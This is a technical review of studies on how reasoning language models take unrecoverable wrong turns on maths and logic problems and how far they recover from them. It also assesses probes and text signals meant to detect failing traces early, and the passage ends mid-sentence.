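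This limit was severe for at least one model. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B averaged 5.8% on AIME 2024 under Jeon and colleagues' limit, but 75.0% in Chen and colleagues' tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens. The sampling settings differed slightly, but Jeon and colleagues also note that their shorter limit often cut off this model's traces. Qwen3-4B was less affected, though its accuracy also rose substantially when they doubled the limit. The curves therefore show that a trace can become unrecoverable under a fixed limit. To separate a wrong line of reasoning from a shortage of tokens, the researchers would have to give every continuation the same large token limit.

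### How far is "often" justified?

Davidov and colleagues wrote that reasoning models "often" start on solution paths that become unrecoverable partway. Whether the census supports them depends on the group being counted:

| PITs as a share of | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Failed attempts | 39% | 38% |
| Failed attempts that were recoverable at first | 88% | 82% |

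"Often" is fair for failures on hard mathematics problems, but it exaggerates how common PITs are across all attempts, since only about one in 13 or 15 was a PIT. The share would probably be smaller on easier problems, where the models fail less.

Part of the result in the last row is inevitable, even though it looks like the strongest support. Once a model has written a wrong final answer, its chance of success is close to zero, so every failure that began with a real chance must lose it at some point. The open questions are whether this happens while the model is still reasoning and how much text follows. For half of the smaller model's PITs, at least 30% of the trace remained. For half of the larger model's, at least 25% remained. Those are substantial amounts, but many other PITs became unrecoverable only shortly before the end.

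There is little evidence on larger models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had fewer failures than the 4-billion-parameter version and a higher share of near misses, but almost the same share of PITs. Two sizes from one family are not enough to establish a trend.

GPT-OSS-120B is the largest model in any of these studies, and its 80% figure comes from the judge, not from a count of PITs. With only 86 failures, sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 71% to 87%. The lower share could mean that larger models correct more of their false assumptions, or that their errors are subtler and the judge missed more of them.

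None of these measurements covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models solve many of the problems that Qwen3 failed, so their failures will occur on harder ones. They may have fewer PITs because they notice more mistakes, or PITs may account for a larger share of their failures because fewer problems are beyond their reach from the start. The existing data are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

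## Do models recover from wrong turns, and what stops them when they do not?

Reasoning models usually recover when researchers insert one wrong step into sound reasoning on a problem the models can solve. They fail to recover far more often from longer misleading passages. A model that continues from the opening of one of its own failed attempts still succeeds fairly often, but less often the further into the attempt it starts. The most direct evidence about why models fail to recover comes from puzzles, where one model's checks missed most of its invalid steps.

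### Correct answers after a sharp drop

Ko and colleagues found 358 traces with at least one cliff, a token at which the success rate dropped sharply. Of these, 116 (32.4%) still reached the correct answer. This share rose with model size, from 28% for Qwen3-0.6B to 52% for Qwen3-8B, and from 23% to 35% across three sizes of Llama. None of the traces contained long reasoning, since even the Qwen3 models ran in non-thinking mode.

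In one trace of Qwen3-4B working on the first problem of AIME 2025, the model's success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the rate rose to 0.80. Neither drop occurred at the arithmetic error itself, a miscalculated 443.

A recovery from 0.16 to 0.80 must be uncommon. A prefix's value is the probability that a continuation from it ends correctly, so it already includes the chance that the model will write "But wait". If more than one in five continuations from the 0.16 point reached 0.80, more than 16% of all continuations would end correctly, which contradicts the starting value. By the same argument, at most one in ten continuations from a prefix with a value of 0.05 can ever reach 0.5.

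Most of the 116 successes were less dramatic. When Ko and colleagues remeasured the first cliff in the 26 successful traces from Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate fell from 66% to 49% at the cliff. In the 17 from Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 68% to 64%, which suggests that many of those cliffs were sampling noise. A model that still has an even chance after a drop will often succeed without a remarkable correction, so the 32.4% figure is weak evidence about how often models recover when success has become unlikely.

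### One wrong step in sound reasoning

Another way to study recovery is to plant an error and let the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by editing the traces of nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition problems that every model had solved, and science and logic problems chosen in the same way.

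The researchers cut each correct trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as rewording the text, while others added noise, an incorrect next step or an invented fact. The same model then wrote eight continuations, and the researchers counted the model as robust on that problem if at least five were correct.

Most of the models passed this test on nearly every problem. One problem was to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, a 14-billion-parameter model rejected the rule and returned to the correct equation. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even with five wrong steps spread through the reasoning. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest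 model recovered least.

Recovery also required more text. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer on average. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote nearly five times as much, but it also did so after a harmless edit.

These conditions favored recovery because the reasoning before the edit was correct, the model was able to solve the problem, and another model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, had written the error. The change of author may have helped the model notice the error. In one example, a model responded with "Wait" to a correct step from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and accepted the step only after checking it. A model's own mistake lacks that cue. The results also leave out some failures, because a problem counts as a success even if three of its eight continuations go wrong.

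### Longer distractions and altered answers

Recovery rates fall when the planted text is longer. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. They cut off the model's reasoning and added the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question. The model then had to notice that the added text was irrelevant to its problem. On average, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding.

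Performance on standard benchmarks did not predict how often models recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. QwQ-32B, which was close to perfect in the single-step experiment, recovered 79.7% of the time in mathematics and 47.9% in coding.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four kinds of passage: rambling text, irrelevant text, text that subtly altered the question, and reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Models could identify most of these passages as unhelpful, but their performance dropped sharply when the same passages were presented as their own reasoning. Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones with short irrelevant passages. Von Recum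 and colleagues point out that this set-up includes none of the model's own earlier reasoning, so the model has no sound work to return to.

An altered solution is closer to an ordinary mistake than these distractions, which mostly test whether a model can keep to its question. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues took the final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the remaining mentions of it by 1 or 10. They put this text at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by the word "Alternatively". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then answered correctly 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the answer was unaltered. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, dropped from 100% to 78.7%.

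Larger models did not always resist the altered answer better. In the DeepSeek family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 64.4%, more than twice the 7-billion-parameter model's score. The test is also unusually hard, because the argument is sound and only its result is wrong. To find the error, the model has to redo a calculation that shows little sign of being wrong.

### The model's own mistakes

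Liao and colleagues also examined reasoning that the models wrote without interference. They sampled 64 traces per problem from two years of AIME and kept the problems that had both right and wrong final answers among their traces. They graded the first step of each trace by stopping the reasoning there and asking the model for an answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 79.7% of traces reached the right final answer when this early answer was right, and 39.7% did when it was wrong.

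The gap persists among problems of similar difficulty. On the hardest third of the accuracy scale, the figures were 56.7% and 14.0%. But an early answer can be wrong even when the reasoning so far contains no mistake. A first step that sets up the right equation without solving it would fail this test, so the comparison partly measures how much work the model had already done.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach a correct answer when they continue from part of a failed attempt. They selected 131 MATH500 problems that the models they compared sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each problem, they took one wrong attempt, cut it at every tenth of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 50.3% of these problems from scratch.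 When it continued from the first 30% of a failed attempt, it succeeded 38.3% of the time, and its success rate fell further as the prefix grew.

| Study | What the model continued from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | Its own sound reasoning plus one wrong step by another model | A majority of continuations on nearly every problem, for most models |
| Li and Goyal | Its own reasoning plus a passage about another question | 74.9% in mathematics, 59.1% in coding |
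| Liao and colleagues, altered answer | A finished solution with the answer changed | 28.5% to 85.8%, depending on the model |
| Liao and colleagues, own first step | A first step that led to a wrong early answer | 39.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | The first 30% of its own failed attempt | 38.3% |

Planted errors and models' own mistakes were tested on different problems, so the raw percentages, which make a model's own mistakes look much more harmful, are not directly comparable. The planted errors appear in problems the models could solve, while Kim and colleagues' model solved only half of its problems to begin with. Starting from the openings of its own failed attempts lowered its accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with 25 points for the distractions in mathematics. Some of those openings may not have contained a mistake yet.

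Only the last two rows of the table concern text that a model wrote on its own, so they are the better guide to ordinary failures. They fit the earlier finding that a model often still has a chance of succeeding after its first serious error.

Training can change how well a model recovers. Kim and colleagues took problems that their model nearly always solved, had it continue from partway through its rare failed attempts, and rewarded it for correct answers. Before this training, starting from the first 30% of a failed attempt lowered the model's score by 12 points. Afterward, the drop was 6.5 points, or 3.3 with a simpler version of the method. The trained models also gained slightly less from correct openings. Training on ordinary problems of medium difficulty instead increased the drop to 16.9 points.

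Li and Goyal found that models trained to imitate a teacher model inherited its poor recovery from wrong turns, even when the training data included only the teacher's correct traces. Recovery rates from these small models may therefore be a poor guide to systems trained differently, including the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a larger token budget buys

If a model needs time to find its mistake, a higher token limit should help. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on AIME 2025 in *To Reason but Not to Stop*. The paper is mainly about pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run, but they also tested the unpruned models. They let traces that were still unfinished after 16,384 tokens continue to 65,536.

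| Unpruned model | Unfinished at 16,384 | Finished by 65,536 | Correct answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15 | 15 | 2 |

With the longer limit, 35 previously unfinished traces produced answers, of which 2 were correct and 33 were wrong. These failures were easier to detect at the lower limit, where the answer was missing. Among the traces that finished, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 44.0% for the smaller model and from 61.9% to 55.8% for the larger.

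Token limits still matter when a solution needs more room, as it often did for Ministral-3 3B in Bulut's experiment. But a trace still running at 16,384 tokens on an AIME problem is usually failing for some reason other than lack of room. The sample is small, with 39 traces from two older models, but it is consistent with most of the long-running traces already being unrecoverable.

### Does the error itself hold the model back?

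The simplest explanation for a persistent mistake is that the model keeps generating from text that contains it. Ko and colleagues provide a test by comparing failed traces just before and just after the first cliff, where the two prefixes differ by a single token. With that token included, the success rate on MATH500 fell from 47% to 15% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 45% to 34% for Qwen3-8B.

The cliff token made success less likely but seldom ruled it out. At least one of 64 continuations was correct in 86% of traces on average with the token in place, and in every trace without it. The 100% figure partly reflects the definition of a cliff, which requires the success rate before the token to be well above zero.

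Whether a reasoning trace recovers depends on the model continuing it as well as on the text so far, and in one experiment the model mattered more. Von Recum and colleagues edited traces 30% of the way through and then had a different model continue them. When QwQ-32B took over from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it passed the robustness test on 97% of problems. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it passed on 67%, about the same as when it continued its own traces.

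Models also often fail when they are given a correct start on problems they can rarely solve alone. Li and Goyal gave models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that the models being tested had solved at most once in eight attempts. With this help, no model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems common to all the models tested. On problems chosen separately for each model, the rates were 20% to 35%.

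Earlier text also influences how a model writes. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning without changing its content, the share fell to about 7% and stayed low after the original model took over. Of the seven edits, rewording caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Several models also wrote much shorter traces afterward, which suggests they checked less.

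The evidence that doubt causes recovery is weaker. Traces that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than those that did not. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after each edit raised the pass rate by 7 to 21 points when the edit was an unrelated passage, but by about one point or less when it was a wrong step or a false fact. The models already corrected most of those errors without the added word, which left little room for improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether "Wait" would help with a mistake that a model had failed to notice.

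### Can a near-certain token cause the failure?

Resampling can replace an unlucky token, but it will not help if the model chooses the same wrong token every time. Ko and colleagues sorted cliffs into three types to see how often this happens. A deterministic cliff is a token to which the model gave a probability above 99%. An uncertain cliff is also the model's most likely token, but has a lower probability. A sampled-off cliff is a less likely token that came up by chance.

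| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% |

(Some rows add up to less than 100% because the researchers left out a rare fourth type.)

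Deterministic cliffs make up a larger share in larger models. Ko and colleagues conclude that, as models grow, more of their failures come from fixed errors and fewer from random draws.

However, the continuation value is an average over the possible next tokens, so a near-certain token cannot lower it much. If the token has probability *p*, the alternatives contribute at most 1 − *p*, and therefore:

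value before − value after ≤ 1 − *p*

When *p* is above 0.99, the real drop is less than 0.01, but a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 0.18. The deterministic cliffs must therefore be mostly measurement noise, unless the software sampled differently before and after the token.

Other results from the same study suggest that some deterministic cliffs are noise. Deleting the first cliff from failed MATH500 traces helped the Llama models, which have fewer deterministic cliffs, more than the Qwen3 and Gemma models. Training Llama-3.1-8B to avoid uncertain cliff tokens raised its MATH500 accuracy from 48.1% to 50.8%, but training it to avoid deterministic ones raised it only to 48.5%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of changing a choice the model is so sure of, although training against harmless tokens would have the same result.

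Near-certain tokens make up 69% of everything Qwen3-8B wrote and 48% of its cliffs. If false cliffs are equally likely to fall on any token, a rough estimate is that about 70% of this model's cliffs are false, compared with about one in eight for Llama-3.2-1B. The apparent trend toward fixed errors could then arise because larger models have fewer real cliffs, so noise makes up a larger share of the total.

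The evidence for unlucky draws is stronger. Less likely tokens make up 3% of Qwen3-8B's text but 18% of its cliffs. When the researchers replaced 17 of these tokens with the model's most likely choice, the success rate rose in 15 cases.

Models do write wrong tokens with near certainty, but only after the earlier text has made success unlikely. If that text leads a model to write a wrong number 99 times out of 100, redrawing the number would rarely help, and a new attempt would have to start further back.

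### Do repetition loops trap the model?

A trace can also fail because the model keeps repeating itself. Nguyen and colleagues' pruning study detects this with a rule from Pipis and colleagues. The rule counts a paragraph as a repeat if, of all the eight-word sequences found in it or an earlier paragraph, at least half appear in both.

On MATH-500, the unpruned 7-billion-parameter model followed a new paragraph with a repeat 2.5% of the time, and a repeat with another repeat 15.7% of the time. Setting 60% of its weights to zero raised these rates to 8.6% and 32.5%. Repetition makes further repetition more likely, but on average even the pruned model moved on after about two-thirds of its repeats. These averages could include some traces that looped until they reached the token limit.

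Each continuation in this experiment started from a point where the text already contained enough to identify the correct answer, so the loops did not follow wrong turns. In ordinary runs with 60% of the weights removed, about 40% of the unfinished MATH-500 traces had already stated the correct answer, typically within the first 13% of the text. Such a trace can become unrecoverable because the model never commits to the answer it has already found.

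The ARBOR study by Li and colleagues provides better evidence on repetition in ordinary reasoning because it tracked an unpruned model, Qwen3-8B, through puzzles and planning problems. Each type of repetition accounted for about 1% of the tokens or less. Traces that derived the same result twice were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length. Comparing traces of equal length leaves out any harm repetition does by making a trace longer, but repetition does not appear to explain most wrong answers on these puzzles.

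### Missed errors and dead branches

Invalid steps, where a result did not follow from what the model had already established, were more harmful. A Qwen3-8B trace with at least one had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer as a trace of the same length on the same task without one. Most wrong answers depended on at least one invalid step, while few correct answers did. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of invalid steps on every type of puzzle.

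When the model checked a result again, it changed its verdict less than 5% of the time. Some of this consistency is harmless, since many of the earlier verdicts were correct. But a second check gives little protection if it repeats the reasoning that produced the mistake. This may be why models correct planted errors much more reliably than their own, although no study has compared the two on the same problems with the same kinds of error.

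Qwen3-8B also returned to possibilities it had already ruled out. In a logic puzzle, for example, a model may reject the assumption that Bob lives in the fifth house and later derive new facts from it, without writing that it has reopened the question. Nothing in a trace enforces the earlier rejection, so the model has to infer from its previous text which options remain open.

In the large majority of these returns, the rejected branch contained no solution. Traces with such a return had about 1.4 times the odds of running out of tokens. The returning steps took up only about 1% of the text, so they cannot directly account for much of the wasted computation. Traces that ran out of tokens also spent a larger share of their text in dead ends than traces that reached an answer.

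Leaving a good branch had a different effect. After Qwen3-8B abandoned a hypothesis that could still have led to a solution, it typically spent about 21% of the trace elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all, compared with 37.5% after it wrongly rejected one. Neither mistake made a wrong answer clearly more likely, because the model often found another route. These figures are less certain than those for invalid steps because human reviewers confirmed few of the flagged abandonments.

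Between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained a complete, correct solution to the puzzle. The model kept searching or checking after finding it, rarely returned to it, and in most cases either gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

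## Can a failing trace be recognised while it is still being written?

Existing detectors can predict from a partial trace, better than chance, whether it will end in a wrong answer, but they are much worse at recognising when the trace has become unrecoverable. They respond largely to problem difficulty or trace length, and no single probe that Subhnil and colleagues tested located the PIT step better than a simple rule based on length.

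Rollouts could estimate the chance of success during generation, but running enough of them for a reliable estimate would usually take more compute than finishing the trace. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that the model produces anyway.

### Three kinds of signal

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest probes use logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the trace will fail. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 3,584 activations per token at each layer.

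Token probabilities indicate how certain the model is about the next token. The usual summary is entropy:

H = −Σ p(*v*) log p(*v*)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A detector can use the average, maximum or trend of entropy over the trace so far.

Text features include the length of the trace, the share of repeated word sequences, and the frequency of phrases that express doubt. They also include backtracking, where the model withdraws a result, revisits an assumption or restarts a derivation. Anyone who can see the full trace can compute these features, whereas a probe requires access to the model's activations.

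Most studies evaluate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing trace gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

### How much does a probe add to the text?

Subhnil and colleagues trained a "confidence probe" on traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The probe is a small neural network that takes activations from two layers at each step and estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. For training, they gave every step of a trace the same label, based only on whether the final answer was correct.

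In principle, this trains the probe to estimate the continuation value. If half the traces that pass through a state end correctly, the best prediction there is 0.5. But this works only if the activations retain everything in the prefix that affects the outcome, which the researchers did not test.

On new problems, the confidence probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead is too large to be chance, but it is smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance as evidence that a probe uses information beyond the text.

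These scores come from the end of the trace, when stopping saves almost nothing. In the middle of the trace, similar probes scored 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.71 for the 8B model when the researchers compared traces on problems of similar difficulty. The end-of-trace scores also depended partly on trace length, problem difficulty, problem source and the form of the answer. Once the researchers removed these effects, the scores fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

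### Which failures does the probe miss?

A failed trace counts as missed if the confidence probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being correct at the final step.

| Share of failures missed | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| PITs | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near misses | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The rates are high partly because most traces succeed. Only 17% of the larger model's traces failed, so a well-calibrated probe's estimate drops below 50% only when the evidence of failure is strong. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but would also flag more traces that would have succeeded.

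The difference between failure types is a bigger problem for futility stopping. Near misses make up about 9% of the larger model's failures but about a fifth of the failures the probe detects. Stopping traces on this signal would let most unrecoverable ones continue and end many that could still succeed.

One possible explanation is that the probe responds to how settled the answer is. By the end of a PIT, the model has often committed to its wrong answer, whereas in a near miss it may not have settled on one. Even after the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, answer position and initial chance of success, the probe was 12.5 percentage points more likely to fail to detect a PIT than a near miss for the larger model, and 3.7 points more likely for the smaller one.

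A second probe used the same activations, but its labels for the failed traces were rollout success rates. This reversed the ranking of PITs and near misses. Given one of each from the larger model, the confidence probe rated the PIT as more likely to be correct 76% of the time, while the second probe did so 40% of the time. The activations can therefore support either ranking. The two probes also differed in other aspects of their design, so the new labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

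Knowing the continuation value itself would be more useful for stopping, since the rule of Davidov and colleagues compares that value with the reward for giving no answer. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict it on failed traces that were recoverable at first. For the smaller model, the probe's estimates were off by 0.123 on average, while always predicting zero gave an error of 0.104. That baseline is hard to beat because so many of the measured rates are zero, but the probe's estimates were still too rough for precise stopping decisions.

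### Can a probe find the PIT step?

If the confidence probe could detect the loss as it happened, its estimate should fall at the PIT step. For the larger model, the estimate there was 3.5 percentage points lower than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position in the trace. For the smaller model, the comparison with similarly positioned steps showed no detectable difference.

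The researchers also trained a probe to find the PIT step from the finished trace. They compared it with a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. The rule works fairly well because PIT steps tend to come late. For the 4B model, it came within two steps of the PIT step in 46.9% of PITs. In the better of two training set-ups, the probe averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only the probe that predicts continuation values, which scored 42.9% against the rule's 50.3%.

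Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one set-up, so the activations probably contain some information about the PIT step. Noisy labels may have hidden more of it, since the PIT labels come from only 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix. A data-processing error may also have hidden some, because for about half the traces the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. The rollout search described earlier scored much higher, but only against labels made from the same rollouts.

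The probe and the length rule both need the finished trace. Detecting a failing trace during generation is harder because the PIT step can depend on text the model has not yet written.

Two failed traces can share a prefix with a low continuation value. If one never recovers and the other briefly regains a good chance of success before failing, the PIT step is at or before the end of that prefix in the first trace and after it in the second. No detector given only the prefix could correctly identify whether the PIT step had been reached in both traces.

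Subhnil and colleagues prove that a prefix determines the exact best reachable value only if all of its possible continuations lead to the same maximum. They did not measure how often this condition fails, and their result cannot explain why a probe that saw finished traces performed poorly.

### Early repairs and late bursts

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied backtracking in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its thinking mode off, scored each line of a trace for backtracking from 0 to 100. The researchers counted lines that scored above various thresholds and grouped them into bursts, in which successive backtracks start no more than 500 words apart.

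At thresholds of 50 and 60 on the 2024 problems, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. Between 77% and 80% of correct traces backtracked at least once, so a rule that stopped generation at the first backtrack would cut off most correct traces.

At a threshold of 20, wrong traces averaged 4.8 bursts of two or more backtracks on the 2024 problems, compared with 1.9 for correct traces. But wrong traces were also much longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752. Dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives about 0.32 bursts per thousand words for wrong traces and 0.33 for correct ones. By this rough measure, the difference in bursts comes almost entirely from length.

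The timing of the backtracks is better evidence. At thresholds of 20 to 40, backtracks made up 21% to 25% of lines in the last twentieth of wrong traces, compared with 4% to 5% in correct traces. Length alone does not explain this difference. However, the last twentieth can be identified only once the trace is finished, and these averages combine easy problems with hard ones.

### Word limits and a live stopping rule

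The researchers then compared a plain word limit for discarding traces with a rule that estimated the risk of failure from the number, timing and clustering of backtracks up to a fixed point. A live system could use this rule, but they tested it by replaying finished traces. The table shows accuracy for the traces that remained.

| Rule | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 discarded | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 discarded |
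|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 73.2% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 12,000-word limit | 80.6% | 29.9% | 71.7% | 38.7% |
| 10,000-word limit | 82.9% | 38.6% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| 8,000-word limit | 71.9% | 49.9% | 54.4% | 61.5% |
| Backtracking rule at 2,000 words | 73.5% | 21.7% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Backtracking rule at 5,000 words | 68.2% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 49.1% |
| Backtracking rule at 8,000 words | 73.9% | 42.7% | 64.1% | 45.2% |
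| Backtracking rule at 12,000 words | 79.4% | 26.8% | 69.3% | 35.0% |

The accuracy figures appear to be averages over problems, with a problem counting as zero if none of its traces remain. A 2,000-word limit gives 10.0% and 6.7%, which match three and two problems out of 30. This scoring would explain why strict limits seem harmful even though short traces are more often correct.

Because each problem counts equally in the table, a rule cannot raise the average just by discarding traces from hard problems. It has to separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. The 12,000-word limit does this, so an unusually long attempt is a warning sign even after allowing for difficulty.

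Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi emphasise that their backtracking rule is far more accurate than a word limit applied at the same early point. But the rule gains almost nothing over keeping every trace. At 2,000 words, it discarded more than a fifth of the traces and barely changed accuracy, which is about what discarding traces at random would achieve. At 5,000 words, it lowered accuracy, although the way problems with no remaining traces were scored may explain some of the loss. At 12,000 words, it improved accuracy, but a plain word limit there improved it more.

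A simpler version that used only the number of backtracks per thousand words did better than the full rule at 5,000 and 8,000 words. In tests on two other models, the full rule improved AIME accuracy by about five or six points for Phi-4-reasoning, but only from 8,000 or 12,000 words onward. It made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Does the detector recognise a wrong turn or a hard problem?

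A detector that recognised only how hard a problem is would still score well on a mixture of easy and hard problems. It could help decide whether to attempt a problem, but it would give the same warning for every attempt at that problem, including those that were going well.

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found an apparently strong signal before the model had written any reasoning. They trained linear classifiers on the activations at the last token of the question. On about 120 contest problems, the classifiers separated those the model would solve from those it would not with 97% to 99% accuracy, across four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

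This signal cannot reflect a wrong turn, because the model had not yet taken one. The models ran at temperature zero, so each problem had only one trace and one outcome. The problems came from four contests that differed in style and difficulty, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the contest. Zhang and colleagues ran further comparisons within and across contests, but they acknowledge that difficulty may explain part of the result.

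Their second detector does follow the reasoning, by counting phrases that express confidence or doubt. It flags a trace when doubtful phrases outnumber confident ones in too many of its sections. The method separated solved from unsolved problems with about 86% accuracy, and for GPT-OSS-20B it worked as early as 2% of the way through the trace. A signal that early is again more likely to reflect the problem itself than a mistake in the reasoning. A live system also could not locate the 2% mark, because it depends on the trace's final length.

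On GPT-OSS-20B, a monitor built on these phrases flagged every failure and no successes. In another test in the paper, the same phrases correctly classified only 85% of that model's problems, so the perfect result may not hold on other problems. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the monitor flagged 63% of failures and also stopped some attempts that would have succeeded.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that most of a probe's signal is present after the first step of reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.787 on the first step alone and 0.800 on the full trace. The paper interprets this as early commitment to a flawed approach, but a hard problem would produce the same pattern. With only 89 traces, either score could be off by about 0.1. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first-step score was 0.686.

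Oladri and colleagues looked for a signal even earlier, in the first 50 to 300 tokens of reasoning on 200 AIME problems. Their probes predicted whether the model would finish within 10,000 tokens, not whether it would make a mistake. The two are closely related, since 90% of finished traces were correct and only 7% of unfinished ones were. But the model ran at temperature zero, which its developer advises against because it can cause repetition, so that setting may explain some of the unfinished traces.

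At token 50, the probe scored 0.615 and a classifier based on entropy and repetition scored 0.541. At token 150, the best of the model's 28 layers scored 0.608. The probe's lead averaged 0.035 over nine positions, which is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.063). The researchers also replaced any score below 0.5 with one minus that score, so even a useless probe would tend to score slightly above chance.

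Difficulty could account for all of this signal. AIME problems get harder through the exam, and a problem's number correlated at 0.43 with whether the model finished. That correlation converts roughly to an AUROC of 0.75 for the problem number alone, well above the probe's 0.61.

A fairer test compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) did this with logic formulas. The model had to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables would satisfy every condition in a formula. A program labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its role, such as proposing an assignment, checking a condition or backtracking.

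When a model both solved and failed the same formula, its failed attempts contained more backtracking. Backtracking made up 3.9% of sentences in Llama3-8B's failures and 2.1% in its successes, and the two other models in this comparison showed the same pattern. Difficulty cannot explain this difference, because the formula was identical. Most other differences, including length, were small or varied between models.

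Sourav and Balwani also built a live warning from these features, with thresholds set separately for each model. It flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer, typically 23 sentences ahead, and 78.2% of OLMo2-13B's. For Llama3-70B it flagged only 35.7%, typically with no advance notice. They do not report how many correct traces the warning flagged, so we can't tell from the 80% figure whether it is useful, since a rule that flagged every trace would catch all the failures.

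On formulas that no assignment could satisfy, features computed before the answer predicted failure little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.507 to 0.570. Features computed from the whole trace reached 0.795 to 0.905, even when those related to the answer were excluded. The signal may differ in reasoning models, because Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are not trained to write such long traces.

### How often would a stop be correct?

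Even a good detector makes many wrong stops if failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failing traces and wrongly flags 10% of successful ones. If 300 of 1,000 traces are going to fail, it stops 240 of them along with 70 of the 700 that would have succeeded, so 77% of its stops are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are going to fail, it stops 40 of them along with 95 that would have succeeded, so only 30% of its stops are correct.

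In general, if a fraction *f* of traces fail, and the detector catches a fraction *c* of failures and flags a fraction *a* of successes:

share of stops that are correct = *cf* / (*cf* + *a*(1 − *f*))

The detector in this example is better than the ones that researchers have tested on large collections of reasoning traces. If the failure scores of right and wrong traces both follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of failures with 10% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.93. Under the same assumption, the scores of Subhnil and colleagues' probes translate as follows:

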